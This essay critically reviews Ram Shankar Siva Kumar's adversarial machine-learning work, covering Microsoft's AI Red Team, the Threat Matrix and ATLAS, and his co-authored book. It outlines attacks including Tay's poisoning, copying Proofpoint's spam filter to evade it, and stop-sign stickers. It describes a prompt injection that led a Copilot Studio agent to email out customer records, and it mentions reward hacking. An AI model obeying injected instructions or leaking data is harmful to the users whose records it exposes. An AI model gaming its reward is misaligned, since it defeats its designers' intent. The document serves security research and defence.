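# Ram Shankar Siva Kumar on AI security and red teaming

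## Siva Kumar's career and the kinds of attack on machine learning

Ram Shankar Siva Kumar is a security researcher at Microsoft and the founder of its AI Red Team, which attacks the company's AI systems to find their faults before others do. His field is adversarial machine learning, the study of deliberate attacks on machine-learning systems and defences against them. The term does not cover the use of AI to attack other targets, as with deepfakes or automated hacking. He did nearly all of his best-known public work with others, starting with interviews with 28 organisations in 2020. The Adversarial ML Threat Matrix, a catalogue of attacks, followed the interviews. In 2023 he published the book *Not with a Bug, But with a Sticker* with Hyrum Anderson, and in 2025 his team reported on its testing of 100 generative AI products.

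### Careers and the founding of the AI Red Team

Siva Kumar calls himself a "Data Cowboy", which is also his job title at Microsoft. Before he became known for attacking AI, he used it for defence. A Bloomberg profile from January 2019 described him as training security algorithms, which are models that watch for hackers and adapt to their tactics. He is also an affiliate of the Berkman Klein Center, a Harvard institute that studies the internet and society. There he works on how to assess the safety of machine-learning systems and on the political and legal consequences of AI safety, which helps explain why he so often writes with lawyers.

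Sources differ on when the red team began. Bullwinkel, Minnich and colleagues, including Siva Kumar, write in *Lessons From Red Teaming 100 Generative AI Products* (2025) that it grew out of earlier red teaming at Microsoft and "was officially established in 2018". CSO Online's *AI red teaming comes of age* (2026), which draws on an interview with Siva Kumar, reports that he launched the team in 2019. Some months could easily pass between a formal start and a working team, but neither source explains the difference. The field was tiny in either year, and Siva Kumar told CSO of a running joke that everyone in AI red teaming would fit on a 14-foot catamaran.

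Who founded the team is also a little less certain than Siva Kumar's own profiles suggest. Cisco's staff biography, *Hyrum Anderson*, credits Anderson with founding the team and chairing its governing board, while Splunk's *Hyrum Anderson's Blog Posts* calls him "a founding member". Short biographies like these are weak evidence of who deserves credit, but Splunk's wording fits most easily with the other evidence. On that reading, several people, including Anderson, set the team up, and Siva Kumar has led it.

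Anderson had a longer career in security research before he joined Microsoft. He holds a doctorate in electrical engineering from the University of Washington, worked at MIT Lincoln Laboratory, Sandia National Laboratories and the security firm Mandiant, and was chief scientist at Endgame, another security firm. At Microsoft he was principal architect of trustworthy machine learning. He left to become chief technology officer of Robust Intelligence, an AI risk firm that Cisco later bought. He now works at Cisco, and Splunk lists his title as senior director of AI and security.

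Siva Kumar is still at Microsoft. *Ram Shankar Siva Kumar*, a profile from NACD, the American association of company directors, lists him as a Partner Research Director, a technology policy fellow at Berkeley and a member of a technical advisory board at the University of Washington. His latest project extends the red team's work outside the company. In *Enhancing AI security through global AI red teaming*, Siva Kumar (2026) announced an External Red Team Alliance, under which Microsoft has made unrestricted gifts to 18 university laboratories on six continents. Microsoft is also recruiting outside specialists to join tests that require languages or technical knowledge its own staff lack.

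### Why a model can fail without a bug

In ordinary computer security, a red team is a group of experts who think like hackers to keep technology safe, as Susanna Ray puts it in an article for Microsoft. The team has permission from the organisation it attacks. It picks an adversary to imitate, looks for weaknesses that such an adversary would use, and reports what it finds, ideally before the product reaches customers. Defenders then fix the weaknesses and attackers look for new ones. In the Berkman Klein Center's *An Inside look at Microsoft's AI Red Team* (2025), Siva Kumar compares this cycle to a game of cat and mouse. Microsoft's AI team began with this kind of work. He told CSO Online that its early job was to imitate hostile states and other persistent, well-resourced attackers.

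The work was distinctive because it targeted machine-learning models. An ordinary program mostly fails because somebody wrote a wrong instruction, which a programmer can find and rewrite. A machine-learning model has no such instruction to fix, because its designers write a training procedure that adjusts a large set of numbers until the model's outputs fit a set of examples. Those numbers encode the rule the model applies, and the examples constrain that rule only for inputs similar to them. The model still answers other inputs, and those answers can be wrong even when all the surrounding code is correct.

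In *AI SECURITY*, which comes from the first chapter of their book, Siva Kumar and Anderson describe an experimental model that the US Air Force trained to detect surface-to-surface missiles. The model scored 90 percent, but in field tests it scored only about 25 percent. The training examples showed missiles only at an oblique angle, and the field tests included vertical ones. Nobody had attacked the system, and the failure can be explained without a programming error. The Air Force never deployed the model.

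### Four kinds of attack

An attacker causes such failures on purpose. The methods differ mainly in which part of the system the attacker touches and what he wants from it.

Evasion means altering an input so that a trained model produces a wrong output. Researchers call the altered input an adversarial example. In 2019 the security firm Skylight Cyber found that appending a certain string of text to a malicious file got it past the AI malware detector sold by Cylance. Skylight could use the same string for each piece of malware. MITRE, an American non-profit research organisation, records the case in ATLAS, its catalogue of attacks on AI systems.

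Poisoning happens earlier, during training. The attacker corrupts the training examples or, as MITRE's *Poison Training Data* notes, their labels. *Failure Modes in Machine Learning* (Siva Kumar, O'Brien and colleagues, 2019) cites an experiment on a model that recommends doses of the blood thinner warfarin. The researchers made 8 percent of the training samples malicious, which changed the recommended dose by about 75 percent for half of the patients. A poisoned model may also behave well on every ordinary test and go wrong only when an input contains a trigger that the attacker chose in advance.

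In model stealing, the attacker queries a model, records its outputs and uses them to build a copy that behaves the same way. One group did this to a credit-risk model on the commercial service BigML with 1,150 queries, in under ten minutes. The owner loses intellectual property, and the attacker can use the copy to practice other attacks. MITRE describes how researchers at Berkeley imitated commercial translation services, developed adversarial examples on their imitation, and used them against the real Google and Systran sites, causing wrong words, vulgar output and dropped sentences.

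The last kind of attack recovers private training data from the finished model. In one example of this, called model inversion, researchers used a person's name and access to a face-recognition model to reconstruct an image of that person's face. Paid online workers could use the image to pick the person out of a line-up with 95 percent accuracy. A more limited version, membership inference, establishes only whether a given record was in the training set. Even that can be damaging if the set consists of, say, patients with a particular disease.

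In the usual vocabulary of computer security, evasion and poisoning damage a system's integrity, while stealing and data recovery breach its confidentiality. Siva Kumar and colleagues find that none of the four kinds of attack violates the traditional notion of authorised access. The attacker logs in with a valid password and submits a picture or a question as any customer would, and the logs look normal. Much of conventional security consists of keeping unauthorised people out, so it does little to stop an authorised user who asks hostile questions.

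### Tay

The best-known case of poisoning happened at Microsoft, two or three years before the AI Red Team existed. The company launched Tay, a chatbot for Americans aged 18 to 24, on Twitter on 23 March 2016. It already had a similar bot in China, XiaoIce, with some 40 million users. Microsoft explained in *Learning from Tay's introduction* (2016) that it had wanted to see whether the idea would work in a very different culture.

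Earlier chatbots answered from scripts, but Tay replied to tweets and, according to Siva Kumar and Anderson, trained continually on new ones so that its conversation would improve. Microsoft advertised this with the line "The more you chat with Tay the smarter she gets", quoted in Fortune (2016). Anyone on Twitter could therefore contribute a small part of Tay's training data.

Microsoft's researchers had taught Tay to ignore problematic conversations, but the safeguard worked on individual dialogues. It could discount one abusive user but did not allow for a coordinated crowd. Users of Reddit and the message board 4chan organised themselves, noticed that Tay drew on language from earlier conversations, and flooded it with racist tweets. The volume and variety of the abuse overwhelmed the safeguard, and Tay continued to retrain automatically on those tweets.

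Within hours Tay was praising Hitler and blaming Jews for the attacks of 11 September 2001. According to Ethics Unwrapped's *A.I. & Trust* (2025), a University of Texas case study, Microsoft deleted the worst tweets, which did not help much, and took the bot offline less than 16 hours after launch. Two days after the launch the company apologised, writing that it had filtered, stress-tested and prepared for many kinds of abuse, but had made "a critical oversight for this specific attack". Fortune reported at the time, however, that Tay apparently had no automated filter even for racist labels and common expletives.

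It is harder to establish how much of the Tay attack was poisoning in the strict sense than most accounts suggest. Tay had a "repeat after me" function that let anyone make it say anything, but repeating a sentence corrupts nothing unless the system later learns from it. In MITRE's account, which PromptRiskDB reproduces, attackers used the function to skew Tay's data, and Tay then repeated the language unprompted to innocent users. The 2019 failure-modes paper also describes tainted conversations feeding back into training, but the source it cites is Microsoft's apology, which mentions a vulnerability without describing it. Some of the offensive replies did come without the command, which fits retraining but would also fit a bot whose original training text was poorly cleaned. Tay clearly shows that a system that learns in public gives its users a way to attack it. It is much weaker evidence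 of how much poisoning it takes to make such a system behave badly, because Microsoft's post contains no figures on the retraining.

### Intentional and unintentional failures

By 2019, research on attacks against machine learning was growing faster than practitioners could read it. Siva Kumar and colleagues counted more than 200 papers on adversarial failures in two years, and wrote *Failure Modes in Machine Learning* to give engineers, lawyers and policymakers a common list of failures. Siva Kumar and Jeffrey Snover were at Microsoft, and their co-authors David O'Brien, Kendra Albert and Salome Viljoen were at Harvard. They tested an early version with Microsoft teams and 23 outside partners, and noticed that developers and lawyers kept translating machine-learning failures into software attacks they already knew, such as data theft from a server.

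The paper divides failures into intentional ones, caused by an active adversary trying to subvert the system, and unintentional ones, in which the system produces a "formally correct but completely unsafe outcome" without an adversary. It lists eleven intentional failures. These include the four kinds above, with evasion called perturbation, and attacks that do abuse access or trust, such as a supplier hiding a trigger in a model it trains for a customer, or an intruder tampering with a model that others will download. The list also includes conventional software exploits.

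Six failures are unintentional. One is reward hacking, in which a system that learns by trial and error earns the reward its designers specified without doing what they intended. Siva Kumar and Anderson give the example of a Tetris program that was penalised for losing, so it learned to avoid losing by pausing the game forever.

The dividing line is the presence of an adversary, which reveals little about what goes wrong inside the model. Noise added to an image by an attacker or by fog can expose the same brittleness, yet the two cases fall on opposite sides. The division is sensible for lawyers, since blame depends on who did what, but less helpful for an engineer deciding what to fix first. The paper cites an objection from other researchers that a stop sign knocked down by the wind is a likelier problem than one subtly altered by an attacker. Siva Kumar and Anderson later greatly widened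 the idea of an adversary to include anyone who upsets the designers' assumptions, which makes attacks harder to distinguish from ordinary use. They count people who wore exaggerated make-up to a workshop on fooling face recognition, and job applicants who hide the word "Harvard" in white type on a CV.

According to the paper, Microsoft used the list to change its development process across the company. Engineers building machine-learning systems had a threat model to work through before release, and security staff had a standard way to classify and rate the flaws they found. This is Microsoft's own account, and the paper gives no count of the flaws caught as a result. Outside the company, *Key Considerations for the Responsible Development and Fielding of Artificial Intelligence* (2021) pointed readers to the eleven categories of attack. As of 2026, Microsoft still lists the taxonomy among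 its AI Red Team documents.

"Failure Modes in Machine Learning" is dated in one obvious way, because it has no separate entry for jailbreaks or prompt injection. Jailbreaks are prompts that get a model to produce what it was trained to refuse. In prompt injection, a language model follows instructions hidden in the text it reads. The closest entry is reprogramming, in which a specially built query makes a model do a task its makers never intended. The paper's example is an image classifier that researchers had turned to counting squares.

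## The interviews with 28 organisations and the Adversarial ML Threat Matrix

After listing the ways machine learning can fail, Siva Kumar and his colleagues asked 28 organisations which attacks worried them and what they were doing about them. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Siva Kumar, Nyström and colleagues, 2020) reported on the interviews. All eight authors worked at Microsoft. At each organisation they spoke to the developer in charge of building models and the person responsible for securing the infrastructure, though sometimes one employee did both jobs.

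### Who answered and what they feared

Eighteen of the organisations had more than 1,000 employees, and ten were small or medium-sized. Ten worked in cybersecurity, five in healthcare and four in government. The others included two banks, a publisher and a food-processing company. Sixteen built their models with standard toolkits such as TensorFlow, ten used machine learning as a service from cloud companies, and two built everything themselves.

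All 28 organisations said the security of their AI systems mattered to the business, but few had done much about it. Five had a working knowledge of adversarial machine learning. Six, all large companies or government bodies, were ready to assign staff to the problem. One security analyst, whose main worries were targeted phishing and malware, said the subject "looks futuristic".

The interviewers went through the eleven attacks from the 2019 failure-modes paper and asked which one would hurt the organisation most. Poisoning got ten answers, model stealing six, model inversion and models with hidden triggers four each, membership inference three and adversarial examples two. Nobody chose adversarial examples in the physical world, such as altered road signs. Siva Kumar and colleagues suggest this was because none of the organisations made things like cars or drones. They also suspect that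 poisoning came first partly because Tay was so well known, and one financial technology company mentioned Tay.

It is harder to explain why adversarial examples got only two votes. Ten of the organisations worked in cybersecurity, where attackers constantly try to get malware and spam past detectors, and adversarial examples are the machine-learning version of that. Perhaps few of the ten ran such detectors, or people named the attack they had read about in the news.

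Many respondents also assumed that somebody else had dealt with the problem. Security analysts expected toolkits from companies like Google and Facebook to have already passed tests against these attacks, and customers of machine-learning services expected the provider to supply robust models. This may be the paper's most useful finding, because it helps explain how an organisation can call AI security important but assign nobody to it.

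### Problems with the numbers

The study's most repeated figure is that 25 of 28 organisations lacked the right tools to secure their machine learning. It comes from the paper's introduction, and Microsoft repeated it when launching the Threat Matrix. The findings section gives 22 of 25, because it leaves out three government organisations that did not answer the question satisfactorily. The larger figure apparently counts those three as lacking tools. That hardly changes the percentage (89 instead of 88), but a government body may have reasons not to disclose good defences. If all three had the tools, the figure would be 22 of 28, or 79 percent. Dark Reading's *Microsoft & Others Catalog Threats to Machine Learning Systems* reports that only three of the 28 thought they had the tools, which is closer to what the interviewers heard.

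A smaller error is that the 28 organisations could each pick only one top attack, yet their answers add up to 29. The table of organisation types also adds up to 29, with 23 organisations in security-sensitive fields where the text has 22. Siva Kumar and colleagues may have entered one organisation twice. Poisoning leads by four votes, so removing one vote would not change which attack came first.

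The choice of organisations matters more than the arithmetic. Siva Kumar and colleagues acknowledge that they included no startups, that most of the sample came from security-sensitive fields, and that most of the organisations were based in the United States or Europe. They asked only about malicious attacks, not accidental failures. They limited the study to organisations with fairly mature machine learning and do not explain how they recruited them. Most of these choices should have made the sample better prepared than industry as a whole. The conclusion that most organisations were unprepared in 2020 is therefore probably right, but the percentages are a poor estimate for the wider industry.

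Later researchers mostly questioned individual practitioners. *Comparative Insights on Adversarial Machine Learning from Industry and Academia* (Kakkad, Chung and colleagues, 2026) summarises three of these studies. Boenisch and colleagues interviewed 72 people and found low awareness of security and privacy threats, because making the product work came first. Mink and colleagues interviewed 21 people and blamed a lack of exposure to the field and its tools. Bieringer and colleagues looked at small companies, where some practitioners took the attacks seriously and others had not heard of them or did not care. Many of these practitioners struggled to distinguish attacks on models from ordinary security threats.

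Kakkad and colleagues modelled their study, published in February 2026, partly on the 2020 interviews. It was much smaller, a ten-minute online survey of 12 professionals. Five had come across security vulnerabilities in machine-learning projects they worked on. Of the eight who had experience with neural networks, five chose poisoning as the attack that best described the threat. Poisoning had also come first in the 2020 interviews. People with a background in security were more concerned about attacks on machine learning, while a background in machine learning made no statistically significant difference.

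I would not put much weight on that contrast. One of the two tests for a machine-learning background gave a p-value of 0.056, and one of the two for a security background gave 0.035. With only 12 people, a single different answer could have moved either result across the usual 0.05 threshold. Kakkad and colleagues also recruited some participants through a 2023 conference, so the answers may be older than the publication date suggests. The studies all suggest that knowledge of the field is patchy, but none returned to the same organisations, so we cannot tell from them how much industry has improved since 2020.

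### From the interviews to the Threat Matrix

Most of the 2020 paper lists twelve gaps between ordinary software security and machine learning. Siva Kumar and colleagues compared machine learning with the Security Development Lifecycle, a set of practices Microsoft developed after the Code Red worm exploited a one-line error in its web server in 2001. For instance, software companies had a standard way to score the severity of a flaw and a routine for shipping patches, but machine learning had neither.

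Red teaming is also on the list. The paper credits Facebook with the first AI red team in industry and calls the practice unexplored elsewhere. This is odd, because Microsoft now dates its own team to 2018 or 2019. Microsoft's documents from 2020 attribute such tests to its Azure Red Team and an Azure Trustworthy Machine Learning team, so the work may have begun before the name "AI Red Team" was used.

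The first gap was the lack of a shared list of attacks on machine learning. Security analysts already had one for ordinary computer networks, MITRE's ATT&CK. It sorts attackers' behaviour into tactics (stages such as gaining initial access) and techniques (methods such as phishing). Each technique has a description, a list of groups known to use it and ideas for detecting it. Siva Kumar and colleagues proposed a similar collection for machine learning, preferably as an extension of ATT&CK, and asked researchers to register new attacks there.

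Microsoft and MITRE released the Adversarial ML Threat Matrix in October 2020. MITRE and its partners cited the interviews as one reason for the project in their first description of it (MITRE, 2020). Five of the interview paper's eight authors contributed to the matrix, as did Hyrum Anderson. Eleven other organisations took part, including IBM, NVIDIA, Bosch, Airbus and the universities of Toronto and Cardiff. Charles Clancy, MITRE's chief futurist, argued that companies would share data on real attacks only through a neutral party they trusted to protect their privacy, and that MITRE could be that party.

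The matrix is a grid with a tactic at the head of each column and techniques in the cells below. Under reconnaissance, for example, an attacker learns about a model from the company's research papers, code and press releases, or by experimenting with the application (TechTalks, *The security threat of adversarial machine learning is real*, 2020). The terms come from ATT&CK, but the tactics refer to the machine-learning part of the network, so "persistence" means keeping a foothold there. Techniques specific to machine learning are shown in orange, and those taken directly from ATT&CK are in white.

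The colours reflect how the known attacks worked. In one exercise, Microsoft's red team used a valid account to find the model file and training data of an internal Azure service. It then searched offline for adversarial examples and submitted them through the service's normal interface. Any security analyst would be familiar with using a valid account to find files, but not with the steps involving adversarial examples.

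Microsoft wrote the matrix for security analysts because it considered protecting machine learning "an infosec problem", and it did not want them to have to learn a new framework. This was sensible, since more than 80 percent of companies in a survey cited by Dark Reading used ATT&CK, and it was analysts who had told Microsoft that the threat was futuristic. But the first version gave analysts little guidance on responding to an attack they had found in the grid, because its creators left defences for later revisions.

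### Copying a spam filter to get past it

In Microsoft's experience, attackers mostly steal a model as a step towards evading it. The clearest example among the first case studies is an attack on the email filter sold by the security company Proofpoint. Will Pearce and Nick Landers presented the attack at the DerbyCon conference in 2019. PromptRiskDB's *ProofPoint Evasion* lists the researchers as working at Silent Break Security. Pearce had joined Microsoft by the time the matrix came out.

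The attack had four stages:

1. Pearce and Landers collected the filter's scores. Proofpoint put them in the headers of emails, where a recipient could read them.
2. They used the emails and scores to train a model of their own that scored messages in roughly the same way.
3. They searched this copy by algorithm for the kinds of content that it scored favourably.
4. They used what they had learned to write malicious emails that got good scores from the real filter.

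The copy makes the third stage practical. Sending thousands of trial emails to a live filter is slow and may attract attention, but nobody at Proofpoint can see trials on a private copy. The first stage also suggests an easy defence, which is to reveal less. The matrix's creators planned to recommend a similar defence against model stealing, which was to give out confidence scores with fewer digits.

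It is less clear how much damage the attack could have done. The flaw has an entry in the public register of software vulnerabilities, apparently the one Microsoft described as the first for a machine-learning component in a commercial system. INCIBE's *CVE-2019-20634* (2020), a record from Spain's national cybersecurity institute, gives the flaw a severity of 3.7 out of 10, which counts as low. Proofpoint pointed out in its *Response to CVE-2019-20634* (2020) that customers commonly run the copied spam detector together with a second scoring service. Raff, Benaroch and Farris, in *You Don’t Need Robust Machine Learning to Manage Adversarial Attack Risks*, also consider the risk low, because the researchers left other parts of the product alone. But they rely on Proofpoint's own response for this, and the case study has no figure for how many of the emails would have got past the whole product.

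### ATLAS and AI agents

In 2021 MITRE, Microsoft and a larger group of organisations released a second version of the matrix under the name ATLAS, according to Yee Wei Law of the University of South Australia. MITRE's *October 2021* (2021) lists 30 techniques, 17 sub-techniques and 15 case studies. By September 2025 there were 66 techniques, 46 sub-techniques and 33 case studies, according to MITRE's *Updates* (2025). The training body EC-Council now gives 170 techniques, a number that probably includes sub-techniques, and 57 case studies. ATT&CK is still far larger, with 227 techniques and 479 sub-techniques for company networks alone, according to MITRE's *Updates* (2026).

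Many of the recent additions concern AI agents, language models that can act through tools such as email or a database. In September 2025 MITRE and the security firm Zenity added attack methods such as planting material in an agent's memory, changing its configuration, and getting it to use its tools to send out private data.

One case study in MITRE's *ATLAS* (2026) includes several of these steps. Zenity's researchers built a customer-service agent in Microsoft's Copilot Studio, modelled on one by the consulting firm McKinsey. The agent read incoming emails, looked up the customer's history and wrote to a suitable consultant. The researchers emailed it prompt injections, first to find out what data and tools it had, and then to make it retrieve customer records and email them out. Microsoft fixed the problem, and the researchers' prompts no longer work, but MITRE warns that other prompts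 might.

In *MITRE ATLAS Grows through Collaboration with CTID and Industry*, Cunningham and Dotter (2026) report more than 45 new techniques and sub-techniques and more than 20 new case studies from a project that began in 2024. MITRE now updates the catalogue monthly. Cunningham and Dotter thank 16 companies, including Microsoft, so the catalogue no longer depends on the people who started it. In February 2026, MITRE (2026) mapped attacks on OpenClaw, an open-source agent, to look for "chokepoint" techniques that attackers rely on, because blocking one could stop several attacks.

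In their 2020 paper, Siva Kumar and his colleagues hoped for a single catalogue covering both kinds of attack. ATLAS remains separate from ATT&CK, although many of its entries link to their counterparts there. In October 2026 MITRE added AI-focused techniques to ATT&CK, which brings the two somewhat closer together.

### How often attacks happen and which ones matter

The Adversarial ML Threat Matrix came with a warning from the start that it was "not a risk prioritization framework". A technique gets one entry whether attackers have used it once or every day. The case studies are also little help in judging how often attackers use a technique, because they were chosen to cover a range of attacks, attackers and systems.

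They also wrote that attacks were being seen "in-the-wild", but the first seven cases in MITRE's *Case Studies Page* (2020) are weak support for that. Only Tay involved people who meant harm. The other six came from researchers and company red teams, and one of them, about a misconfigured code repository at the face-recognition company Clearview AI, involved no adversarial machine learning. However, two of the four cases added by early December involved real attackers or an unknown actor.

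The launch material gave one figure for frequency, a forecast by the research firm Gartner. As Microsoft quoted it, 30 percent of "all AI cyberattacks" through 2022 would use poisoning, model theft or adversarial samples. The project's description dropped the word "AI", making the figure 30 percent of all cyberattacks. In MITRE's announcement, however, Clancy said he thought people often overstated the risks of AI, and repeated a power industry saying that the electric grid's most dangerous adversaries are squirrels.

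MITRE has since made the evidence easier to judge. Each technique now has a label: "feasible" if it has worked in research, "demonstrated" if it has worked in a red-team exercise or on a realistic system, and "realized" if a real attacker has used it. Case studies carry the label "exercise" or "incident". In one run of twelve, numbers 25 to 36, eight are exercises and four are incidents. In the incidents, criminals:

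- used stolen passwords to resell access to language models;
- hid malware in model files on the sharing platform Hugging Face;
- sold a deepfake tool for defeating identity checks at financial companies;
- altered brand logos by hand so that phishing pages would fool an image classifier.

The altered logos fooled the classifier, but other parts of the detection system caught the pages. Real attackers seem to prefer simpler methods than the ones researchers study, though twelve cases are too few to be sure.

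Raff and colleagues go further and argue that many supposedly real-world cases of adversarial machine learning were not malicious or did not happen outside research. For a typical company, they rate evasion as realistic, model stealing and inversion as solvable with existing methods, and poisoning as unrealistic or impractical. These ratings nearly reverse the fears in the 2020 interviews. However, the ratings rest partly on their own judgement, and they left out attacks made without algorithms, such as the one on Tay, the most famous example of poisoning. They also make exceptions for governments, banks and companies whose models go into other companies' products.

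Their cost model shows why the missing frequencies matter. Hardening a model against attack usually makes it less accurate on ordinary inputs. Suppose an ordinary model is right 95 percent of the time, every attack on it succeeds, and a hardened model resists attacks. If all errors cost the same and training costs nothing extra, hardening is worthwhile only when the loss of accuracy is smaller than the ordinary accuracy multiplied by the share of inputs that are attacks. That limit is 0.95 percentage points if one input in 100 is an attack, and less than 0.01 if one in 10,000 is. A company can use ATLAS to learn how an attack would work, but it has to find the share of attacks in its own logs.

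## The book "Not with a Bug, But with a Sticker" and the writing on law and insurance

Wiley published *Not with a Bug, But with a Sticker* in May 2023. Siva Kumar and Hyrum Anderson wrote it mainly for people who make decisions about AI in business and government, and they are donating the proceeds to two charities. The title plays on T. S. Eliot's line about the world ending "not with a bang but a whimper".

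### The stickers on the stop sign

The sticker in the book's title comes from an experiment on a real stop sign. In *Robust Physical-World Attacks on Deep Learning Visual Classification* (2017), Eykholt, Evtimov and colleagues used a few black and white stickers to make an image classifier read the sign as a 45 mph speed limit. The book opens with this experiment. O'Reilly's *Do You Want to Be Part of the Future?*, an excerpt from the first chapter, describes Ivan Evtimov nervously holding the sign in Seattle's Magnuson Park, waiting for a car to pass.

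An algorithm designed the stickers, which resemble graffiti. The researchers photographed signs from various distances and angles and added artificial variations, such as changes in brightness. The algorithm then searched for one pattern that would push the classifier towards the wrong answer on average across all these images, with penalties for large changes and for colours a printer could not reproduce. To place the stickers, the researchers first let the algorithm alter the whole sign, then confined the pattern to the areas where changes had the most effect.

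The researchers tested the signs on two classifiers they had built, one trained on American road signs and the other mostly on German ones. For the stationary test, they photographed each sign from 15 positions between 5 and 40 feet away. For the driving test, they mounted a smartphone on a car, drove straight at the sign from about 250 feet away at up to 20 mph, and checked every tenth frame of the video. An attack counted as a success only if the classifier gave the wrong answer they had chosen, which was a speed limit of 45 for the American classifier and 80 for the German one.

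| Change to the stop sign | Classifier | Success, stationary | Success, driving |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poster covering the whole sign | American | 100% | 100% |
| Stickers reading "LOVE" and "HATE" | American | 66.7% | not reported |
| Abstract stickers | American | 100% | 84.8% |
| Abstract stickers | German | 80% | 87.5% |

These rates are high, but the researchers had full access to the classifiers and cropped each image by hand so that the sign filled it. When they cropped at random instead, success with the abstract stickers fell to an average of 70 percent on the American classifier and 60 percent on the German one. The classifiers still gave some wrong answer at least 90 percent of the time.

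A car also has to find the sign in a street scene before reading it. Lu, Sibai and colleagues (2017), in *Standard detectors aren't (currently) fooled by physical adversarial stop signs*, ran images and videos from an earlier version of the experiment through YOLO and Faster R-CNN, two standard programs that do both jobs. Both programs detected the altered signs about as well as ordinary ones. Lu and colleagues suggested that such programs frame a sign slightly differently each time, which disrupts the pattern. They claimed only that nobody had yet fooled a detector with a physical object, not that detectors were immune. Within months, Eykholt and colleagues reported that an improved version of their attack had fooled YOLO.

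The experiment is good evidence that someone can control a classifier's output by changing a physical object in a way most people would ignore. But neither group tested a self-driving car, which would probably compare several frames before acting and could also check a map, so the results are a poor guide to the risk of crashes.

### The book's argument and its main witness

Siva Kumar and Anderson argue that companies and governments are adopting AI much faster than they are securing it, and that anyone who adopts an AI system also takes on its weaknesses. They also say many attacks need hardly any skill. Members of a Facebook group promoting ivermectin got past the site's filters by writing "horse paste" and "Moo juice". The artist James Bridle designed a self-driving system and trapped it inside two rings of salt, which it misread as lane markings. More than 300 Chinese-backed Twitter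 accounts posted videos with nearly identical captions, each ending in a few random characters. Siva Kumar and Anderson credit those characters with defeating Twitter's spam filter, but this example is weaker than the others because the posts might have got through without them.

To show that the threat is serious, the book relies mainly on the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence (NSCAI), which the US Congress set up in 2018. Siva Kumar and Anderson tell the Commission's story through Ylli Bajraktari, a former Pentagon official who had fled the war in Kosovo. He was teaching himself about machine learning at the National Defense University when Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google and the Commission's chair, asked him to run it. In its 756-page final report, published in March 2021, the Commission warned that America was not prepared "to defend or compete in the AI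 era".

Siva Kumar and Anderson twice quote the Commission's statement that attacks are already affecting commercial machine-learning systems. But the footnote to that statement in NSCAI's *Emerging Threats in the AI Era* cites an October 2020 Microsoft blog post by Siva Kumar and Ann Johnson announcing the Adversarial ML Threat Matrix. Two sentences later, the Commission reports that only three of 28 organisations had the right tools to secure their systems, citing Siva Kumar's own interview study. The Commission also told government agencies to develop a framework for such threats, and cited the Threat Matrix as an example in a footnote.

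The Commission and the book are therefore largely one source on how common attacks were. The warning may still be right, but a reader of the book could easily think that a government inquiry had confirmed it independently. The Commission is better evidence of Siva Kumar's influence than of how common attacks were. Congress put more than 19 of the Commission's recommendations on AI generally into the defence authorisation act for 2021. In November 2022 the Pentagon's AI office asked industry for testing tools, including tools to measure resistance to attack.

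The book also argues that companies are slow to act because security earns them nothing, while new features win customers, according to the notes in McHale's review, *Not with a Bug but with a Sticker*. O'Reilly's *The Big One*, an excerpt from the last chapter, recounts an earlier warning, when seven hackers from the Boston group L0pht drove to Washington to brief the Senate. The chairman asked whether they could really make the internet unusable within 30 minutes.

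### "200 million times"

Siva Kumar and Anderson cite David Evans, a computer security professor at the University of Virginia, to show how far AI security lags behind. By their account, Evans said that an attack on an operating system's protections should have less than a 1 in 400 million chance of succeeding. Attacks on machine-learning models succeed about half the time, even when developers have hardened them with the best available methods. Based on these figures, they ask whether we really tolerate AI that is 200 million times less robust than operating systems.

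A table in Evans's slides for *Shrinking and Exploring Adversarial Search Spaces* (2017) gives a different figure for system security, 2⁻³², or about 1 in 4.3 billion. With that figure and a success rate of one half, the ratio would be about 2 billion. Siva Kumar and Anderson may have dropped a zero, or Evans may have given them another figure in conversation. The higher of his two estimates for machine learning in 2017 was 2⁻⁶, or 1 in 64, but the table in his *Is "adversarial examples" an Adversarial Example?* (2018) appears to include 2⁻¹, or one half. The figures look more like rough illustrations for a talk than measurements.

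The larger problem is that the two odds measure different things. In 2017 Evans labelled the column as the success rate of "random guessing". A probability of 2⁻³², or about one in 4.3 billion, is the chance that one blind guess gets past a defence. An attacker who succeeds half the time against a hardened model searches for a weakness, typically with an algorithm that uses detailed knowledge of the model. The equivalent for an operating system would be a skilled hacker looking for a programming error, and such hackers succeed far more often than once in 400 million tries.

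The odds also depend on whether an "attempt" means a single query or a whole attack. In Evans's 2018 talk, an attack that could only send images to a small classifier and read the answers needed about 60,000 queries on average. Its odds were roughly 1 in 60,000 per query, however often the whole attack eventually succeeded. The book switches from one meaning to the other in its comparison without telling the reader.

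Better evidence comes from another column in Evans's table, which lists whether defences come with mathematical proofs. Such proofs are "required" in cryptography and "common" in system security. For machine learning, Evans wrote "rare!" in 2017 and "making progress!" in *Can Machine Learning Ever Be Trustworthy* (2018). One method he presented there could prove, for 970 of 1,000 handwritten digits, that no small change to the image would fool the model undetected. However, such proofs worked only for tiny models, and other researchers often broke defences that lacked them.

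Robustness has improved since then, but nobody has solved the problem. Raff and colleagues still considered the available defences expensive in 2023, and in 2025 the American standards agency NIST was describing ways of "mitigating and managing the consequences" of attacks. The book's figure of one half has no single current equivalent, because the success rate depends on the model, the size of the change an attacker may make, and how much the attacker knows.

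### A survey of more than 80 organisations

The book also contains a newer survey. Siva Kumar and Anderson surveyed more than 80 organisations, and the vast majority had no plan for responding if someone poisoned their training data or stole a dataset, according to an August 2023 Associated Press article carried by Fortune. The two wrote that most of the industry "would not even know it happened" and called the state of security for text and image models "pitiable".

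The article does not describe its sample, so the 80 may or may not include the 28 organisations from 2020. One sign of possible overlap is in O'Reilly's contents list for *Not with a Bug, But with a Sticker*, where part of the last chapter is titled "This Looks Futuristic", which is what a security analyst told the interviewers in 2020. But the chapter could quote an old interview that was not counted in the new survey. It is safest not to add the two samples together or treat one as confirming the other, also because the earlier questions were about tools and this result is about response plans.

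The finding is plausible, since an organisation that does not monitor its training data has no obvious way to notice poisoning, let alone respond to it. But "pitiable" is a judgement, and an organisation without a specific plan for dataset theft may still have a general plan for stolen data that includes many of the same steps.

### Reviews and the arrival of language models

The favourable comments that booksellers print with *Not with a Bug, But with a Sticker* include two from people with ties to its authors. Frank Nagle, then at Harvard Business School, had written an article with Siva Kumar, and he praised the book's accessible writing. Nate Fick, who called the book "compelling and persuasive", used to run Endgame, where Anderson once worked.

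McHale, a reader who finished the book in December 2023, accepted its argument but rated it only "maybe". McHale's main complaint was that the book keeps its references on a website, the printed address had stopped working, and the list does not connect sources to particular statements. McHale called the authors lazy. The criticism matters because a reader would need those references to check the 1 in 400 million figure or trace the Commission's warning.

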